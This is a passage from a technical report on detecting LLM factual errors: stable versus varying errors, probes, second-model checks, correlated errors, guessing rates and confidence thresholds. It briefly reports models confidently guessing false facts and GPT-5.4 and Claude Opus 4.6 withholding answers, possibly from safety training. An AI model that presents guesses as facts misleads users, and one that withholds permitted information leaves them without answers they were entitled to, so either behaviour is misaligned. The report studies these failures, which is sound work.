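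Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on equal numbers of stable and varying errors, each mixed with correct answers. One detector was semantic entropy, a resampling method that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread across the groups. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
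| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.46 is slightly worse than guessing. This is partly by definition, because the method relies on variation and these errors were chosen because they don't vary. The other three rows are better evidence that stable errors are hard to detect. The probe, a small classifier, was trained on labelled answers to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is wrong, and even it did clearly worse on stable errors.

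Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sampled three answers per question and divided the false ones into "Ghost" errors, where most of the answers agree, and "Flickering" errors, where they don't. For example, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Asked who composed *The Mission*, it gave a different wrong answer each time. Plain disagreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.34–0.55 for Ghost errors and 0.80–0.96 for Flickering ones. Because agreement had also defined the groups, the researchers tried to avoid circularity by keeping the groups fixed and measuring variation in the wording and meaning of the whole responses instead. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

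Ghost errors made up 59–77% of the false answers from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These include cases where only two of the three sampled answers agreed, so a smaller share would meet Tan and colleagues' stricter test.

Changing the prompt doesn't remove stable errors either. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use "prompt multiplicity" to describe cases where different versions of a prompt give about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, more than half of the answers could change with the prompt, while accuracy hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the models were about as inaccurate as on Med-HALT but mostly repeated the same errors across prompts.

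Ganesh and colleagues tested models on a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, for whom amoxicillin is the safer drug. Llama3-8B changed its answer when they shuffled the options, but Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, every time. They conclude that existing detectors mostly detect consistency rather than correctness. In the Turing check, rewording the one-hop question would therefore expose "Cambridge" only if the model's answer changed with the wording.

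If repetition and rewording both fail, a detector can look for differences inside the model. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, suggest that a well-learned fact rests on many examples, while a "stubborn" error rests on a narrow piece of memorisation that a small disturbance can upset. Their method isolates the name in the model's answer and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that answer would change the model's weights. It then adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates the gradient again. With g for the first gradient and g′ for the second, the score is:

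score = (length of g) × (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′)

A high score marks a suspect answer. The method did better than detectors based on entropy or hidden states, but it needs access to the model's weights. It could in principle give "Cambridge" a low weight before the closure is built, which would remove the need for a conflict.

### What stable errors imply for composed claims

All these studies test answers to single questions. Most of the questions are one-hop, although two of the studies also use HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset. None of the studies compares a model's direct answer with one derived from its atomic facts, so applying their results to composed claims requires inference.

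Suppose a model writes out its steps and always joins the facts correctly. Of every 100 atomic facts, 6 are stable errors and 4 are varying errors, and errors are independent across hops. For a two-hop claim, both facts are right with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and neither is a varying error with probability 0.96², or about 0.92. The difference, about 0.11, is the share of claims that are false in the same way every time. These make up 59% of the false claims, so the check's recall is at most 41%, even if every varying error produces a contradiction.

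A larger model might have the same 6 stable errors but only 1 varying error. The share of false claims would then fall from 19% to 13.5%, but 85% of those false claims would rest only on stable errors, so the check's recall would be at most 15%. If the pattern Tan and colleagues found continues in larger models, they will make fewer errors, but the check will miss a larger share of them.

Written reasoning can still reduce confident errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at cases where at least 80% of 50 sampled answers agreed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer was wrong in 39% of these cases without written reasoning and 28% with it. But these questions require a lot of reasoning, and working step by step is less likely to correct a false fact that the model recalls.

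### How training can make a false fact stable

Written reasoning may also create stable errors during training. In reinforcement learning, a program samples many reasoned answers to a question and makes the ones with a correct final answer more likely. This reinforces the whole text, including any false statements in the reasoning. For example, if a model writes that Turing took his doctorate at Cambridge, corrects this to Princeton and ends with the correct answer, "the United States", the training also reinforces the sentence about Cambridge.

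Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether training reinforces a model's false facts, using six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They extracted false facts from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false fact as one option. Then they compared how often the model chose the false fact before and after the training step that had rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions left out of training. Retracting a false fact changed the result by at most 0.18 points in any model.

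The increase of about five points is modest. A model that picks a false option won't necessarily write it unprompted, but the models also became more likely to generate the false statements as free text. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 27–55% of the sentences in the reasoning as containing a false fact. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and the models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the false facts. A checker relies on "I don't know" to mark gaps in the fact set, so this training could replace some of those gaps with definite but false answers.

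### Asking a second model

The simplest remedy is to ask a second model the same one-hop questions and compare the answers. If one model always answers "Cambridge", another may answer "Princeton". However, the check then loses the advantage of not needing an outside source, and someone still has to find out which answer is right when the models disagree.

Encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. The other 90.4% include questions that Llama also got wrong, either in a different way or inconsistently, so they can't all be counted as correct answers.

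Darshan and colleagues compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which write by filling in masked text over many steps. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, only 67 produced Ghost errors in both. Checking a second model can therefore expose a doubtful answer even when that model also gets the question wrong.

To use a second model as a detector, Tan and colleagues fed it the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on its hidden states. They combined this probe's score with that of a probe on the first model:

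combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on separate validation data. On both sets of questions, adding the second model improved detection of stable errors for all four models tested. AUROC rose by 0.015 to 0.082 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets.

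A comparison of four second models suggests that much of the gain may come from the second model being better. The answers are from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, where a probe on that model alone detected stable errors with an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
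| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

On their own, the two small models did slightly worse than the first model, but they still improved the combined score, so using a different model does help. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the first model's probe added nothing. Someone who already has access to a much stronger model might do better to ask it the original question. For the strongest model available, there is no stronger one to ask, so the remedy depends on whether other models make different errors.

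### When models share their errors

Several models might share the "Cambridge" error. Turing studied at Cambridge, and many texts mention the two together, so any model trained on those texts could learn the same association.

Kim and colleagues found that two models often choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and they also looked for the causes. On the larger of their two sets of multiple-choice results, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. But two models with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more errors even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to get a useful second opinion on a leading model's answers.

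These shares are not comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple choice leaves few ways to be wrong. Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models gives a rough idea of the difference. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, or 71%, compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 gets about half of such questions wrong, so Sonnet repeated roughly 40% of its errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated about the same share, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 25%. The sample is small, and some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, but the overlap is well above 9.6%.

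Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but identifying a correct model for each question would have required the answer key.

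Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss for models that judge other models' answers. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. If n judges all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.21 are equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

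A checker is more likely to catch these false facts if it uses a second model that differs from the first. *HalluScore* (2026) found a 65.8% overlap between the questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated. The overlap between GPT-5 and other models was often below 35%, partly because GPT-5 hallucinated less. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* estimates how differently two models write without needing labelled questions. It compresses their responses together and measures how much shared pattern the compression finds. Across 38 models, the rate of shared wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though the excess was about half that of the most similar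 pairs.

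## Unstable, guessed and missing facts

A false fact that a model repeats every time mostly makes the check miss errors. A false fact that the model guessed is less likely to match the composed answer, so it can contradict a true claim and lower precision. When the model gives no fact, the check can't decide the claim, which lowers coverage, the share of claims it can decide.

In the third version of the Turing example, a guess causes a false alarm. The model correctly answers "the United States" to the composed question, but it does not reliably recall the university. In ten separate conversations, it answers "Cambridge" five times, "Princeton" three times and "Harvard" twice. A checker that samples only one answer has an even chance of storing "Cambridge". The program then adds "Cambridge is in the United Kingdom", derives "the United Kingdom" and returns CONTRADICTED for the model's true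 answer. A system that replaces flagged answers would swap the true answer for a false one. If the checker had stored "Princeton" or "Harvard", the program would have returned SUPPORTED for the same claim, even though "Harvard" is also false.

Guesses like these may explain many of the false alarms that Madhwal and colleagues found with the smallest models, because the researchers prompted the models to answer even when unsure.

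### Four conditions and how they show

The checker's records help to tell the causes of a bad or missing fact apart. The counts in this table are made up.

| Condition | What the records show | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses | The answer changes: Cambridge 5, Princeton 3, Harvard 2 | False alarms, and verdicts that change from run to run |
| The model knows the fact in one direction only | Turing leads to Princeton 9 times out of 10, but Princeton never leads to Turing | No verdict on claims that start from Princeton |
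| The entity is rare | A handful of facts, or a long list that differs in every run | Both false alarms and missing verdicts |
| The model declines | "Unknown" or an empty list every time | No verdict |

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024) reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, a text that mentions Turing before Princeton trains a model to predict Princeton from Turing, but does little to train it to predict Turing from Princeton.

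The curse probably still affected GPT-4.1 in 2025, since the model could rarely name the missing spouses that Ghosh and colleagues asked about. Newer models may do better, especially if they reason in writing, which lets them list candidates and test each one in the direction they know. A checker can measure the problem in a particular model by asking for facts that a source confirms in reverse and counting the failures.

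A program can avoid part of the problem by reversing facts itself. Once the fact set includes "Turing took his doctorate at Princeton", a rule can add "Princeton awarded a doctorate to Turing", so the checker doesn't have to ask the model for it. This only works if the checker has already asked about Turing. If a claim is about an unnamed mathematician with a Princeton doctorate, the checker has to start by asking about Princeton, and the model may never name Turing.

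### How reliable the facts are

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) used the GPTKB prompt to test 20 models on 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, judged whether these texts supported, contradicted or left open a sample of the facts the tested models gave. It also judged how many of the facts in the texts each tested model had given.

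Giordano and Razniewski define precision as the share of supported facts and recall as the share of source facts recovered. Both describe the facts and don't directly measure flags.

| Model | Supported | Left open | Contradicted | Share of source facts the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 15% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 28% | 5% | 26% |
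| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 36% | 6% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44% | 37% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 57% | 4% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 76% | 7% | 16% |

These are the highest and lowest shares of supported facts among the 20 models, plus five in between. Newer models may score higher.

If the judge was right, between 67% and 95% of GPT-5.4's facts were true, depending on how many of the open ones were true. Two independent facts would then both be true between 45% and 91% of the time. At the low end, the check would be only a little better than useless, and at the high end it would be good. Some of the open facts were certainly true. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, while the retrieved texts mentioned only Kolkata. Others were probably invented, since texts seldom contradict a detail that only a model has come up with.

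The relations that the sources contradicted most often include location, country, nationality, place of birth and date of birth. One model, for instance, described the Belgian photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart as French. Many of these relations allow only one value, so a source that gives a different value contradicts the model's. A false employer would usually have counted as open, because a person can have several employers. The check relies on the same relations to find conflicts, so errors in them are especially likely to cause false alarms.

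No model gave more than 35% of the facts in the sources. If a checker builds its fact set in advance with an open prompt, many claims will therefore remain undecided, and asking directly about the missing facts can fill only some of the gaps. Reliability also varies between versions of a model. In an earlier test of nine OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 had the highest share of supported facts, 86%, but it gave only 17% of the source facts, far fewer than GPT-5.1.

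### Rare entities and empty answers

DeepSeek V3.2 was less reliable about obscure subjects. Sources supported 37% of its facts about the least popular subjects and 48% of those about the most popular. GPT-5.4's facts about obscure subjects were less complete but no less reliable. It gave 34% of the source facts about the least popular subjects and 47% of those about the most popular, while sources supported 69% and 62% of the facts it gave. GPT-5.4 seems to have been more cautious about obscure subjects.

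Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and an underground railway in Dresden. The right response was an empty list.

| Model | Non-existent subjects with at least one "fact" | Total "facts" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

A checker can do the same by mixing a few invented names into its questions. If the model makes claims about these invented people, its claims about obscure real people need extra scrutiny.

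An empty answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, such as places or animals. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model reluctant to give information about people. If so, biographical claims such as the one about Turing would be undecided unusually often.

The evidence of withheld facts was clearer for Claude Opus 4.6. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before answering, but for only 15 at high effort. The share of source facts it gave rose from 17% to 31%, while the share of its own facts that the sources supported fell from 71% to 54%. The share they contradicted stayed at about 5%, so most of the drop came from facts that the sources neither supported nor contradicted.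 Asking again at higher effort is therefore a reasonable response to "unknown", provided the checker tests the new facts as strictly as the others.

When the prompt limited GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling data on web pages, the share of its facts that sources supported rose from 55% to 77%, but the share of source facts that it gave halved to 12%. The contradicted share barely changed, from 6.2% to 5.9%. The narrower prompt mostly removed facts that no source could confirm or contradict, so it may improve the check's precision less than the rise to 77% suggests.

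### How often models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined answers)

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

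The guessing rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. So it was wrong on 88% of the remaining 47%, or about 41% of all questions.

The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the guessing rate of 11%, this implies that the model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and did not answer 37%. On a revised version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon answered only slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but gave far fewer false answers.

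A model that knows little can also have a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. A model can also guess less without losing knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy.

Three hypothetical models illustrate how guessing affects a fact set. Each knows 60% of the facts a checker asks for and has the guessing rate of a different real model. The 60% is made up, and facts are assumed to be independent across hops.

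| Guessing rate | False facts per 100 questions | Declined per 100 | Share of given facts that are true | Two-hop claims with both facts given | Both facts true, when given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59%, as for GPT-6.2 Astra | 24 | 16 | 72% | 70% | 52% |
| 50%, as for Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 4%, as for Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 38 | 97% | 38% | 95% |

If all three models knew equally much, the check could be used to judge about half as many claims from the model that guesses least, but it could rely on nearly all of that model's facts. Everyday questions are mostly easier than those in AA-Omniscience, so all three models would probably know more than 60% of the answers, and guessing would matter less.

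### Dropping doubtful facts

A checker can treat guesses as if the model had declined to answer, by removing facts that the model repeats too rarely or reports with too little confidence. In the Turing example, a threshold of seven matching answers out of ten would keep all three universities out of the fact set, so the true claim "the United States" would be undecided instead of contradicted. A threshold would not catch a stable error, such as the model answering "Cambridge" ten times out of ten.

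In a constructed example, a checker tests 1,000 direct answers, of which 400 are false. Each answer depends on one uncertain fact, such as someone's university, and one fact the model always gets right, such as that university's country. The model gives the same answer at least seven times out of ten for 700 of the uncertain facts, and 95% of those answers are true. For the other 300, only half are true. When the direct answer and the answer derived from the facts are both wrong, they match half the time.

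If false direct answers are equally common in both groups, the threshold has these effects:

| | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Precision | Recall | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 363 | 111 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Threshold of 7 out of 10 | 273 | 21 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 300 |

The threshold removes 90 false alarms and 90 correct flags. Flags on the 300 doubtful facts were right only half the time, so ignoring them loses little, but 120 false answers now go untested.

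In practice, a model that is unsure of the university is probably also more likely to get the country wrong. If half of the 400 false answers fall among the 300 doubtful facts, the threshold raises precision only from 0.82 to 0.89 and lowers recall from 0.86 to 0.49. A threshold that looks good on precision alone can therefore leave the claims that most need checking without a verdict.

Repetition is not always the best signal. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The models reported a confidence with each answer, then answered each question three more times in separate calls.

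| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reported with the answer | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Confidence reported in a second call | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement among three more answers | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Agreement is at a disadvantage because it is based on only three samples and can take only four values. But four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight also recurred in all three repeats. Reported confidence caught more errors than agreement did, and it looks much better here than in Hou and colleagues' tests of older models. The scores are rough, though, because there were only eight or nine errors per model.

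The confidence threshold is also hard to choose. In the second call, DeepSeek's average confidence was 0.78, although 91% of its answers were right, so a threshold of 0.8 would discard many true facts. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question about confidence and left the answer unchanged, confidence crossed 0.8 for 4–9% of the answers. A checker should therefore settle on the wording before choosing the threshold on labelled facts from the same model.

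They also had DeepSeek write 100 single claims for short biographies, each with a confidence. Confidence averaged 0.92 for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for the five that it contradicted, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.9. Sonnet, the judge, initially marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those labels. Automatic audits of facts can evidently overstate the number of errors, so claims marked as contradicted are worth checking by hand.

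### Auditing each relation

Another remedy is to look up a sample of facts for each relation and exclude the relations on which the model does badly. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote 19,137 questions about 50 relations, most of them with 400 subjects each. The open models they tested are now old, but performance varied greatly between relations. Llama 3.1 70B did well on citizenship and on which body a moon or planet orbits, but much worse on some other relations.

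Their results also show that an audit with strict matching can exclude a relation even when the model can answer a fair share of the questions about it. On a harder set of questions, the same model scored zero on singers' voice types when its answers had to match the answer key exactly, but 45% when the program forced it to choose from the values that the database lists for that relation.

Part of the improvement came from the list narrowing the choices. On the main set, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 32% to 46% with the short lists, but only to 36% when the program allowed any of 3.6 million names. An auditor who wants to measure what the model itself will contribute should therefore accept synonyms and leave out the list.

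In the Turing check, a person might look up 40 facts for each relation and confirm all 40 about a university's country, but only 30 about where someone took a doctorate. The two Wilson intervals wouldn't overlap, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding the doctorate relation would leave every claim about the country of a doctorate undecided, since each one depends on it. Excluding a weak relation makes more sense when few claims need it. Otherwise the checker can apply a stricter confidence threshold to that relation or look up its facts. If the sample is large enough, the audit should also separate well-known subjects from obscure ones, because a good average can hide poor results on obscure subjects.

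### Looking the facts up

Checking claims without a search saves time and money. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods for doing this on nine sets of single claims, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". They used three small models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Average AUROC |
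|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's words | 0.69 |
| The model reasons and gives a truth score | 0.72 |
| INTRA, a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.73 |
| The model gives a truth score after reading five search results | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.84 |

INTRA estimates whether a claim is true from each of the model's middle layers and combines the estimates. It took about a twentieth of the computing time of the method with search and did equally well on Llama 3.1 8B. It did better than the other methods on rare and popular entities, while using the probability of the words failed on the rarest ones. But INTRA needs access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial models don't provide.

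Search improved the small models by only about 5 points, and a larger model without search did better than any of them. Search results can be irrelevant or wrong, and many of the facts in *Beyond Questions* remained undecided even with an encyclopedia article and 20 web pages. The checker should therefore record "not found" as undecided, as it does when the model declines to answer.

Lookups are most useful for the facts that a threshold would drop. In the first version of the constructed example, the checker could look up the 300 doubtful facts and keep the other 700 from the model. If the source covered all 300 and was always right, the check would flag 393 of the 400 false answers and 21 of the 600 true ones, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98. The source would supply only 300 of these 1,000 facts. Meyer and colleagues also recommend checking an outside source when confidence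 is low.

Once a fact comes from an outside source, however, the check no longer tests whether the model contradicts itself. If the checker replaces a model's stable answer "Cambridge" with "Princeton" from an encyclopedia, the program rightly flags "the United Kingdom", but the conflict is between the model and the encyclopedia. The flag is then only as reliable as the encyclopedia. The fact set should record where each fact came from so a reviewer can tell whether a flagged claim conflicts with the model's own facts or with outside evidence.
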